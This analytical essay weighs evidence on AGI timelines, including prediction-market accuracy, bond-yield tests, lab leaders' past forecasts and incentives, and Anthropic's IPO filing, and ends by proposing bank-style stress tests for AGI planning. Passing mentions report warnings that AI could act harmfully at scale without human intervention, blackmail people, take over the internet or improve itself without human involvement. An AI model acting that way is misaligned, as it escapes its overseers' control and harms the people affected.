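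Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with one of the previous year's failed predictions. The State of AI Report had predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents, and that spending on advertising by AI agents would reach $5 billion. Agents started buying things, but neither figure was confirmed. Readers learned that the trend was real but still small, which a vaguer prediction could not have shown.

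Lee also acknowledges that the prediction may be more of a declaration than a measurement, and that leaving out the definition could be more honest than choosing one that decides the answer. But readers then supply their own definitions. For example, etnet reported the prediction as AI that surpasses broad human intelligence, a definition missing from the original.

### What to watch for in 2027

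Two of the State of AI Report's other predictions (the first two rows of the table below) are more useful for testing the disagreement about AGI.

| Subject | Would favour early dates | Would favour later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | After a month of working for customers, an agent fails half as often on unfamiliar tasks, though its underlying model hasn't changed | Agents improve only when a new model comes out |
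| AI research | An AI team that sets its own agenda beats human-led research with equal time and computing power | AI does more of the work, but progress doesn't speed up |
| Long tasks | AI completes two-week software projects at 80% success | Success falls off sharply after a day or two |
| Finished software | Releases and downloads grow along with the amount of code | Human review keeps absorbing the gains |
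| Tasks chosen with a sceptic | AI solves most of the Marcus–Brundage tasks | AI still solves only a few |

The last row refers to the ten challenges behind a bet, running to the end of 2027, between the sceptic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027 and estimates that at most four of the challenges had been solved by the end of 2025.

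The first two tests matter most because they concern the abilities the two sides disagree about most. They are also hard to judge because, as Lee points out, companies measure failure rates differently and someone has to decide what counts as beating human researchers. A result from an independent group would be much stronger evidence than a company's announcement.

Slow progress in 2027 would support later dates for AGI only if companies had kept training at full speed. If they had paused for most of the year, we would learn little from the slow progress about how hard AGI is to build.

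## How far to trust market prices on AGI

If a lab announces a breakthrough in 2027, market prices can respond within minutes, but the next expert survey may be months away. Traders also have money at stake, while Metaculus forecasters risk only their scores. Those forecasters update quickly too, though, as their AGI medians showed between July and October 2026.

These are good reasons to expect accurate prices, but most of the evidence comes from questions that settle within days or months. AGI contracts differ from those questions in several ways.

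### How accurate the platforms have been

A market is well calibrated if events priced at 60 cents happen about 60% of the time. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) tested this on 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each contract closed. Prices were fairly accurate and improved as closing approached. Cheap contracts were the main exception. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, so these events happened much less often than the prices implied.

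Market prices are less reliable when settlement is further away. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. More than a month before settlement, prices tended to be too close to 50%, overstating the chances of unlikely events and understating those of likely ones.

Le measures this by taking the log odds of a price, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and estimating the multiplier that makes them match how often events happened. On Kalshi the average multiplier was 0.99 in the last hour, which is almost perfect, and 1.32 beyond one month. Applying 1.32 to Kalshi's April 2026 prices for an AGI announcement by any company would cut the chance before 2027 from 17% to about 11% but leave the 48% chance before 2028 almost unchanged. This correction is rough because Le doesn't estimate a multiplier for AI contracts, and the multipliers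 beyond one month ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports.

Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices were on the correct side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before they settled. Always guessing "No" would have been right in 74% of its settled yes/no markets, so the 90.4% is less impressive than it sounds. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) measured how often Polymarket had given at least a 50% chance to events that happened. One day before the first news report, it had done so for all 51 central-bank rate decisions in the sample but for only 56% of the 208 unscheduled geopolitical events.

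Traders were much better at predicting whether something would happen than when. A week before the US struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket gave a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year but only 20% by the end of February. Fan and colleagues studied 282 sets of contracts, each set covering one question with different deadlines, and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing.

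That is a serious weakness for forecasting AGI, because much of the disagreement is about the date. In June 2026 Kalshi's traders gave a 73% chance of an AGI announcement before 2031 and 64% before 2029. Together, these imply an 88% chance (64 ÷ 73) that an announcement made before 2031 would come before 2029. The 88% deserves less trust than the 73%. Wars differ from AI announcements, but in both cases a few insiders choose the date and have reasons to keep it secret.

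*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, an older analysis, reports a Brier score of 0.207 for Metaculus forecasters on 64 yes/no questions about AI. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who knew nothing could score 0.25 by answering 50% every time. The forecasters did modestly better than that.

Manifold is harder to judge. An analysis in Asterisk (2026) covered 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket markets on subjects that might help people make decisions. Too few questions overlapped to compare their accuracy with that of Manifold or Metaculus, and the analysis concluded that the real-money platforms hadn't been shown to be more accurate than older forecasting methods. The author runs FutureSearch, whose AI forecasters compete with the markets, but the lack of a fair comparison still weakens the case for assuming that real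 money makes Kalshi's AGI price better than Manifold's.

The AGI contracts' record is too short to show whether their prices are accurate. Early in 2025 the real-money markets gave roughly a 25% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, and at the end of 2025 they gave about 13% for 2026. Even if both prices were exactly right, there was a 65% chance (0.75 × 0.87) of no announcement in either year, so a second year without one would be only weak evidence that the prices were too high.

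Skill at forecasting short-term questions may not carry over to AGI either. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed widely about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. If forecasting skill were enough to settle such questions, the two groups should have moved closer.

### Money locked up until the deadline

A trader who bets against AGI has to wait until the deadline to collect. Suppose a trader is certain that a two-year contract will settle as "No" and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A "No" share that pays $1 in two years is worth $1 ÷ 1.05², or 90.7 cents, today, so this trader won't pay more than that for it. The price of "Yes" can therefore be about 9 cents even if nobody believes AGI will arrive by the deadline.

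Something similar happened in Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. "No" traded at around 96 cents for months, according to *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026). A buyer would have earned about 4.2%, but only by tying up the money for most of the year. Someone who took the price literally would have concluded that traders saw a 4% chance that he would return. Gebele and Matthes estimate from many such near-certain contracts that Polymarket's traders wanted a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year for locking up their money.

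Interest on open positions weakens this effect. Kalshi has paid a variable rate since October 2024. Polymarket introduced a 4% rate in September 2025, but only for selected long-running markets, so an AGI contract may not qualify. The table shows how high a "Yes" price can stay when every trader is certain of "No" and could earn 5% elsewhere.

| Time until settlement | No interest on positions | 4% interest on positions |
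|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 1.0 cent |
| 2 years | 9.3 cents | 1.9 cents |
| 4 years | 17.7 cents | 3.8 cents |

The last column is slightly optimistic, because platforms pay interest on a position's current value. If a trader spends $500 on shares and their value falls to $250, the trader earns interest on only $250. Some traders could also earn more than 5% elsewhere, for example in a rising stock market.

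Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so none of this applies to them. Manifold's traders can't spend mana outside the site, but they can use it in markets that settle sooner, which gives them a similar reason to avoid markets with distant deadlines.

Economists disagree about how large the effect is in practice. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a 2013 study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, an older exchange, which found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Maresca then ran simulated markets in which AI models did the trading and the true probability was known. Extending the deadline from four days to two years added only 0.72 points of error, and paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Interest also raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. But AI traders may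 behave more rationally than people, so the Intrade figures are probably a better guide to markets without interest.

Lock-up pushes low prices up and high prices down, because even a trader who is certain of an outcome won't pay a full dollar to bet on it. Near 50 cents, both sides tie up about the same amount, so the two effects mostly cancel, and lock-up explains very little of Kalshi's 48% price for an announcement before 2028. It also explains less than 3 points of the 12% that Polymarket gave OpenAI in June, because that contract had only seven months left. The rest must have come from something else, such as genuine belief or careless betting.

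### Thin trading and wide price gaps

Long deadlines also keep traders away, which leaves AGI markets small. In April 2026, open interest (the value of bets still outstanding) in Kalshi's AGI contracts was only about $1,200 to $4,100. In a market that small, one person with a few thousand dollars could probably move the price a lot. Trading in Polymarket's contract on OpenAI was more typical. It had reached $78,000 by June, close to the $82,000 median that Asterisk found for markets on wars, bank failures and similar risks.

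In a thin market, traders may not be able to buy or sell at the headline price. Kalshi displays the price of the last trade. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a contract on US inflation in May 2025, when "Yes" cost 32 cents and "No" cost 72. Buying "No" at 72 is the same as selling "Yes" at 28, so the market's estimate was between 28% and 32%, while the site showed 28%. The gap between the buying and selling prices can be much wider on contracts that rarely trade. The study left out contracts with a final gap above 20 cents or less than $1,000 traded, so its good results don't cover the thinnest markets.

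Thin trading mostly adds noise, without pushing prices consistently up or down. As evidence for small markets, *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.3 million markets, found smaller forecasting errors where the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Its explanation is that niche subjects attract informed specialists and few casual gamblers. Asterisk's results are less encouraging for the AGI contracts, which last at least 90 days. Among markets that long, those with more trading were more accurate, but Asterisk found no clear relationship among shorter ones.

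Casual traders probably push AGI prices up. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyzed 41.6 million trades and found that Kalshi's traders bet too much on "Yes" in markets that mostly settle as "No". Contracts on whether a company will announce AGI by a given date have so far followed that pattern.

### Who trades, and what they know

People choose whether to bet on AGI, and Sarma and colleagues warn that certain kinds of technologist may be overrepresented among those who do, with different views from those of a more representative group. If these people are unusually enthusiastic about AI, they would push forecasts towards early dates. Defenders of prediction markets reply that traders don't have to be representative if mistakes cost them money. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied more than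 a century of election betting and found that traders never resembled the electorate. In Kalshi's 2024 election market, the money came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, yet 60% of it backed Republican positions. Many people seem to have bet on the result they expected, regardless of what their neighbours wanted.

That is a good answer to the worry that AI enthusiasts bet on what they hope for, but a weaker one if most traders share a mistaken theory of how AI will develop. Traders with bad theories of politics regularly lose money on elections, but traders can be wrong about AGI for years before losing any.

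Manipulation could push the price either way. Sarma and colleagues note that people with a stake in AI companies might want to change public beliefs about when AGI will arrive. An investor hoping to attract more money might push the price up, while a company hoping to avoid regulation might prefer it low. The usual defence against manipulation is that traders can profit by correcting a false price, but this incentive is weaker when the deadline is distant. Correcting a 10-cent error earns 10 cents a share whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years, so over the longer period a government bond may pay better.

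Insider trading should make prices more accurate, at least shortly before an announcement. It is also a real danger. Asterisk reports that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. But insiders' trades may come too late to help a planner. Fan and colleagues cite a report that six new accounts made about $1.2 million by betting in the hours before the strike on Iran. Across their wider sample, no group of accounts helped to predict events within days once the researchers accounted for current prices. A sudden jump in an AGI price might also show only that someone has seen a draft press release.

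Disputes over resolution can also move the price in either direction. "Yes" becomes more valuable if traders think a judge will accept a vague claim, and less valuable if they expect a strict reading. Clear questions usually settle as expected. When Fan and colleagues used the first qualifying news report to decide contracts on their dated events, their results matched Polymarket's 98% of the time. But they had chosen events that a single report could settle. A report of an official OpenAI statement could settle a question in the same way, whereas no single report could settle Manifold's question about whether AI can do any intellectual task.

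### The interest-rate test

Bond markets avoid the problem of thin trading because investors have trillions of dollars at stake. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, and those who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Both groups would push rates up.

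A standard model of saving makes the argument more precise:

real interest rate = *ρ* + *θ* × expected growth in consumption

Here *ρ* measures impatience, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, while expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Long-term real rates in 2023 were far below 11%, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI within the next 30 years.

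Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later studied US bond yields around the major AI releases of 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Taken at face value, this suggests that the releases made investors expect less growth or fewer extreme outcomes. But yields respond to a release only if it surprises investors, so they could also fall after an impressive model that investors had expected to be slightly better. The study also covered few releases, and plenty of other news affects bonds.

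The broader test has problems too. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would lower rates. Government borrowing and central banks also affect rates, so nobody can attribute a given rise to AI with much confidence. An investor who disagrees with the market would have to bet against bonds for years, with no guarantee that other investors would come to agree. The profit would also be useless to the investor if AI killed everyone.

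Low rates are also much weaker evidence against a small chance of AGI than against a large one. In the example above, moving from certainty of 2% growth to a 10% chance of 10% growth raises the expected rate by only about 0.8 percentage points. Other influences on rates could easily mask a change that small. AGI might also arrive without fast growth, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The bond market is therefore decent evidence against a widespread, confident belief in an imminent economic boom, but we can't use it to distinguish a 5% chance of AGI in 2027 from a 15% chance.

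### A rule for reading an AGI price

A market price on AGI is best treated as a range of probabilities that nobody has a good reason to trade against. The range comes from the current prices for buying "Yes" and "No", not from the last trade.

Suppose "Yes" costs 16 cents, "No" costs 90 cents and the contract settles in a year. A trader who could earn 5% elsewhere needs an expected return of at least 5% from either bet:

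- buying "Yes" is worthwhile only if its chance is above 0.16 × 1.05, or about 17%;
- buying "No" is worthwhile only if its chance is above 0.90 × 1.05, or 94.5%, which means that the chance of "Yes" is below 5.5%.

Anyone who puts the chance between 5.5% and 17% won't trade at the current price, so the price doesn't show where in that range the true chance lies. If the platform pays 4% interest, the range narrows to about 9% to 16%. Both ranges are for the chance that the contract pays out, so the planner still has to adjust them for the difference between an announcement of AGI and AGI itself. A planner whose decision depends on whether the chance is 6% or 16% can't use this price to make it.

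## How far to trust lab leaders' dates

Lab leaders know things traders don't, because they can see models their companies haven't released. But their companies may gain if people believe AGI is close. One way to weigh these considerations is to check the leaders' earlier predictions, though few were specific enough to grade.

### What the leaders predicted and what happened

Dario Amodei made the most disputed prediction. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The 90% prediction therefore had to come true by 10 September 2025. Whether it did depends on whose code he meant, which he didn't say.

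If he meant all code, he was clearly wrong. That spring, Google said AI wrote well over 30% of its new code, and Microsoft gave a figure of 20% to 30%. Both had adopted AI earlier than most companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public list of AI predictions and their results, marks this one as missed.

If Amodei meant code at Anthropic, his prediction came true, but late. He said in October 2025 that it had already come true inside the company, but Anthropic's later figures make that doubtful. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The company's figure for September 2026 is over 90%. If the share passed 90% between those dates, it took 15 to 18 months to get there, rather than the six months at most that Amodei expected. He may have been counting differently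 in October, for example by including code that nobody merged.

The table sets this prediction beside others that are specific enough to check.

| Leader and date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, an AI could seem like a well-educated person during an hour's conversation | Roughly right |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong |
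| Amodei, November 2024 | AI will probably score about 90% on SWE-bench, the software bug test, within a year | Close, with a best score of 80.9% on the Verified version |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce | Too hedged to grade |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for all code, and 9 to 12 months late at Anthropic |
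| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will "likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights | Probably right, at least in mathematics |

Musk didn't define "smarter", but the systems of 2025 couldn't learn a new job over several months, so he was wrong by any demanding definition. He also has a history of predicting things too early. In 2019 he expected more than a million self-driving Tesla taxis on the road in 2020.

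AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's prediction about agents as missed too, which seems harsh. By December 2025 agents were doing most of the programming for some engineers, though few other workplaces had changed much. Altman wrote only that his prediction "may" come true, so almost no result could have proved him wrong.

The leaders did best on abilities that researchers can test and worst on how quickly people would use them. That is mildly encouraging for AGI dates, because AGI is usually defined by what a system can do. But AGI is a far broader ability than fixing software bugs, and Musk's prediction about intelligence in general was wrong. Six predictions are also too few to calculate a meaningful success rate for any leader.

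### Why lists of famous predictions mislead

By August 2026, five of the 12 predictions in AI Forecast Ledger had been settled, with one hit and four misses. This 80% miss rate isn't a reliable estimate for AI forecasters in general, because the site, by its own description, records "the loudest public predictions", and bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones.

Selection can make even good forecasters look bad. Suppose ten people forecast the date of AGI, and their dates are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of three years. The earliest date will typically be about 4.6 years too early. If newspapers quote only the person who gave it, the whole group will seem far too optimistic.

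Deadlines make this worse because the first results come mostly from people who chose early dates. A prediction for 2025 can already have failed, but the ledger still lists as pending Hassabis's older forecast of AGI in five to ten years and LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away.

The graders also have to decide what a prediction meant. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as missed because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That increase shows that his advice was bad, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about how well AI would read scans.

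The ledger's one hit has the opposite problem. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has never led a lab, with predicting that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the probability at no less than 16%, while his fellow researcher Paul Christiano had put it at 8%. Both thought it would probably not happen. Yudkowsky deserves credit for coming closer than Christiano, but a list of hits and misses can't show that.

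### What older predictions of AGI show

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which analysed 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each prediction to a single year and measured how far that year was from the date of the prediction. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, as a popular theory holds.

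Armstrong and Sotala's paper was wrong that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, though people still cite it for that. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that the finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts divided the same forecasters into groups, people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, probably because people who think AGI is close are more willing to spend their careers on it. The same selection probably affects the people who start and run AI labs.

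The 95 predictions also have the same bias towards bold claims as the modern ledger, because they came from public statements. Most had not yet come due in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could compare them with each other but could rarely check them against events. Today's leaders also don't fit the old pattern, since they give dates one to three years away. Their forecasts will soon turn out right or wrong, which makes them riskier for the leaders and more useful to everyone else.

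### Who gains from an early date

Investors give lab leaders their clearest incentive to predict early dates. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic hoped to sell roughly $100 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It effectively told investors that its potential market was worth $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of all knowledge work in 2025. The sooner investors expect AI to do much of that work, the more they should pay for the shares.

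Anthropic still has the incentive after its listing. Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* reports that Anthropic's shares closed below their $83 offer price on 24 November, so the company has shareholders to reassure. OpenAI has yet to list, and Kalshi's traders gave it about a 28% chance of officially announcing a listing by June 2027.

An early date may also help with recruitment, since joining a lab today seems more important if AGI is two years away than if it is twenty. The evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. Anthropic told investors that it might fail to keep key staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also listed Amodei's reputation as a business risk, which gives him a reason to avoid predictions that will soon look foolish.

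A company's aims on regulation can push its dates in either direction. A company that wants governments to act quickly has a reason to stress how close AGI is, and Anthropic's "late 2026 or 2027" forecast first appeared in advice to the White House. A company that wants to avoid new rules may prefer to sound ordinary. Some companies want rules they have helped to write. A Los Angeles Times columnist calls the system that the big AI companies have proposed "tantamount to self-regulation" (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

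OpenAI once had an unusually direct financial reason to declare AGI. Its contract with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use, and OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had arrived. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since removed most of this incentive. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim of AGI, and Microsoft gained rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI came first. OpenAI would still have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI, but in April 2026 they agreed that the payments would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Explanations of OpenAI's current statements about AGI that rely on the old contract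 are therefore out of date.

These incentives are a reason to discount early dates but not to ignore them. Hassabis was still giving dates in the 2030s while working for a company with much to gain from excitement about AI, so incentives can't fully explain what leaders say.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in its prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Amodei therefore has much more reason to be careful in a prospectus than in an essay or a podcast.

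The prospectus is more cautious. In September he had warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the filing's warning, which gives no timeframe, that AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

In January Amodei had also written that in one to two years, one generation of AI might be able to build the next on its own. The closest statement in the prospectus, as paraphrased in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, is that "near-future models" could substantially automate AI development. Even if "near-future" also means one to two years, "substantially automate" is a weaker claim than building a successor alone.

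Amodei and Anthropic's prospectus differ most on work. Amodei's powerful AI could do anything that a remote worker does on a computer. According to Cabot Wealth's investor newsletter *Anthropic's S-1*, the prospectus describes AI's potential to make knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive", which spreadsheets also did.

The lack of dates in Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't show that the company doubts its own forecasts. Its lawyers had good reason to leave dates out whatever Amodei believed, because a company is more likely to be sued for promising too much than too little. Long lists of risks are also normal in these filings, according to an expert on stock market listings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. US courts don't usually treat a sincere opinion as false just because it turns out to be wrong, so Anthropic could probably have included a carefully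 worded forecast, but it had little to gain from doing so.

The prospectus does support part of what Amodei says in public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic told investors, under legal liability, that it is betting on AI that builds AI. It didn't tell them that the bet would succeed by 2027.

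### Private information, costly statements and spending

The best reason to trust lab leaders is their early access to new models, and Amodei's prediction about code is a useful test of how much that access helps. He also knew how Anthropic's engineers worked, and he was predicting only six months ahead. His inside knowledge helped him foresee a large change, but not its timing. Even on the reading most favourable to him, his prediction came true 9 to 12 months late.

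Part of the problem may be that insiders see a new model's most impressive results first, while many of its failures appear only after thousands of customers have tried it. Insiders with the same information also disagree. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independent forecasters would still need access to what the labs know, and Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company could give them some of that access.

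Leaders are also more believable when they say things that could hurt their companies. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Three days later it published a warning that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and Fortune reported that it was urging an industry-wide pause. Amodei repeated the call to slow down in September, weeks before the public filing. A company that cared only about its share price would be very unlikely to say these things while preparing to go public.

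The stock market so far gives little support to the cynics' reply that talk of danger is good advertising because a technology that could take over the internet sounds valuable. Teleborsa describes a persistent sell-off in technology shares at a time of growing questions about AI safety, so the warnings may well be costing Anthropic money.

A better objection is that a lab gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down unless everyone does. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic won't slow down alone. In a pause, all its main competitors would have to stop too, so Anthropic would keep its place in the race. The calls are still decent evidence that Amodei is sincere about the danger, but he could be sincere and still be wrong about the date by several years.

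Spending is harder to fake than a predicted date. Cabot Wealth reports that Anthropic has committed to pay $895 billion through 2045, mostly for computing power, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists two of the largest deals: at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, by 2029. Sarma and colleagues regard investment like this as an informed bet by people with something to lose.

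These contracts are a bet on demand for AI, though, not necessarily on AGI. The payments due by 2030 come to about $108 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.9 billion, or about $68 billion a year. That would need to grow by about 60% to cover the payments alone. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times that of a year earlier. A company growing anywhere near that fast could sensibly sign these contracts while expecting AGI in 2035. Amodei has said he won't buy computing power on the assumption that the revenue from powerful AI will arrive on time.

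### When several leaders agree

Similar dates from four leaders are not four separate pieces of evidence, because the leaders watch the same models and have close professional and financial ties. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Google, where Hassabis works, is a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic expects to pay Musk's company about $3.1 billion a month from December.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their combined forecast is worth as much as this number of independent ones:

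*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

If four leaders' forecasts have a correlation of 0.7, they are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasts. A hundred leaders' forecasts would be equivalent to only 1.4. The true correlation is unknown but probably high, because the leaders would all be wrong if the current methods stopped working. A forecast of early AGI from someone with no stake in a lab, or from a former sceptic, should therefore count for more than one from a fifth lab leader.

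### How far to move on a new date

A new forecast from a leader should change an outsider's mind only to the extent that it was surprising. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if AGI is coming by then ÷ chance of the statement if it isn't)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027, and a lab leader who has been saying "one to two years" since January says it again. There is perhaps a 90% chance he would repeat it if powerful AI were coming by then, and perhaps a 75% chance if it weren't. His statement is therefore 1.2 times as likely in the first case as in the second, which should raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to about 12%.

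If a leader who has always given dates in the 2030s announces that he expects powerful AI in 2027, an outsider might put the chance of that announcement at 30% if he is right and 10% if he is wrong. The announcement is then three times as likely if he is right, so the outsider's estimate should rise to 25%. Hassabis made a similar change in 2026, but his range starts in late 2028, so his change should raise an outsider's estimate for 2028 and 2029 much more than for 2027.

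These inputs are guesses, and an outsider who thinks a leader is mainly talking to investors should choose a ratio closer to 1. The ratio should also be closer to 1 for a second leader who makes the same announcement a week later, because both leaders are probably reacting to the same models. An outsider who started at 10% and doubled the estimate after each such announcement would reach 80% after three, despite learning little from the second and third.

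## What a stress test is and how it has been applied to AGI

Someone who has weighed the market prices and the lab leaders' statements may still not know whether the chance of AGI in 2027 is 5% or 20%. Bank regulators have a similar problem with severe recessions. They choose a bad scenario without trying to settle its probability, work out what it would do to each bank, and use the results to help decide how much capital banks should hold.

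### How central banks test banks

The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes its scenario as "severe but plausible" and states that it is neither a forecast nor a set of events that the Bank thinks likely. In the scenario, world trade falls by 20%, gas prices rise by 300%, UK unemployment reaches 8.5%, house prices drop by 28%, and the Bank's interest rate rises to 8%. The test covers seven banking groups, which account for 75% of lending by UK banks.

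The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) describes a global recession using 28 variables. US unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, and share prices fall by about 58%. When it announced the final version in February, the Federal Reserve (2026) warned against reading its scenarios as predictions.

The central bank then estimates how much each bank would lose on its loans and investments and how much it would still earn. From this, it calculates how much capital the bank would have left to absorb further losses. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets and $12 billion of capital. If it lost $9 billion in the scenario, it would have $3 billion of capital left, or 3% of those assets. If the required minimum were 4.5%, the bank would be $1.5 billion short.

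In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks in its test would together lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, and every bank would stay above the 4.5% minimum. The results normally help set each bank's capital requirement, but this year the Fed is leaving requirements unchanged while it reviews public comments on its models.

The Fed also publishes a baseline scenario, which is close to the average of professional forecasts. Because the baseline is separate from the stress scenario, the Fed can describe a severe recession without anyone having to believe that one is coming. Both central banks tend to make their stress scenarios harsher when the economy is doing well, because risks build up in good times.

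### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test begins with the damage and works backwards to a cause. In 2026 the European Central Bank asked each of 110 banks to write a geopolitical scenario that would lower its capital ratio by three percentage points. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains that typical falls in past European crises were 2.25 to 2.5 points, so a three-point fall was harsh but not extreme.

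The banks had to choose the scenario that mattered most to them, even if another was more likely. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East, and others wrote about Taiwan, Ukraine or cyberattacks. The banks couldn't assume that governments would give them new support.

The exercise revealed weaknesses that a capital ratio alone would not. Some banks assumed that they would keep increasing lending during a crisis. Many planned similar emergency measures, which might work for one bank but would be less effective if all of them acted at once. Some banks needed an extraordinarily severe scenario to reach the target, which could mean that they were very safe or that their models barely responded to worsening conditions.

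### What carries over to AGI

A ministry can separate scenarios from forecasts, as central banks do, but its staff still need some reason to consider AGI by 2027 plausible. Central banks use past crises to judge plausibility, but AGI has no precedent, so the ministry has to rely on forecasts. Even in the AI Impacts survey, where the median forecast was much later, respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

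The ECB's ban on assuming a rescue is also useful in planning for early AGI. A plan shouldn't depend on the labs agreeing to pause, or on AI solving the problems it causes. And if every government plans to hire the same few hundred AI security specialists in an emergency, most of those plans will fail at the same time.

Central banks running stress tests know roughly how many borrowers default in a deep recession, but nobody has records of how AGI affects tax revenue or hospital staffing. Bank stress tests also have a pass mark, whereas a labour ministry would have to set its own, such as paying every new claimant within four weeks. Without a standard like that, participants can agree that AGI would be difficult and then change nothing.

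The reverse test may therefore suit AGI better, because an institution knows more about its own breaking point than about future AI. Suppose a government gets 40% of its revenue from taxes on wages and could not cope with a 10% fall in total revenue. Revenue from wage taxes would have to fall by 25% to cause that (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1). Officials can then ask how AI could cause such a fall, and how quickly. They may find that systems well short of AGI would be enough, in which case the date of AGI is the wrong one to plan around.

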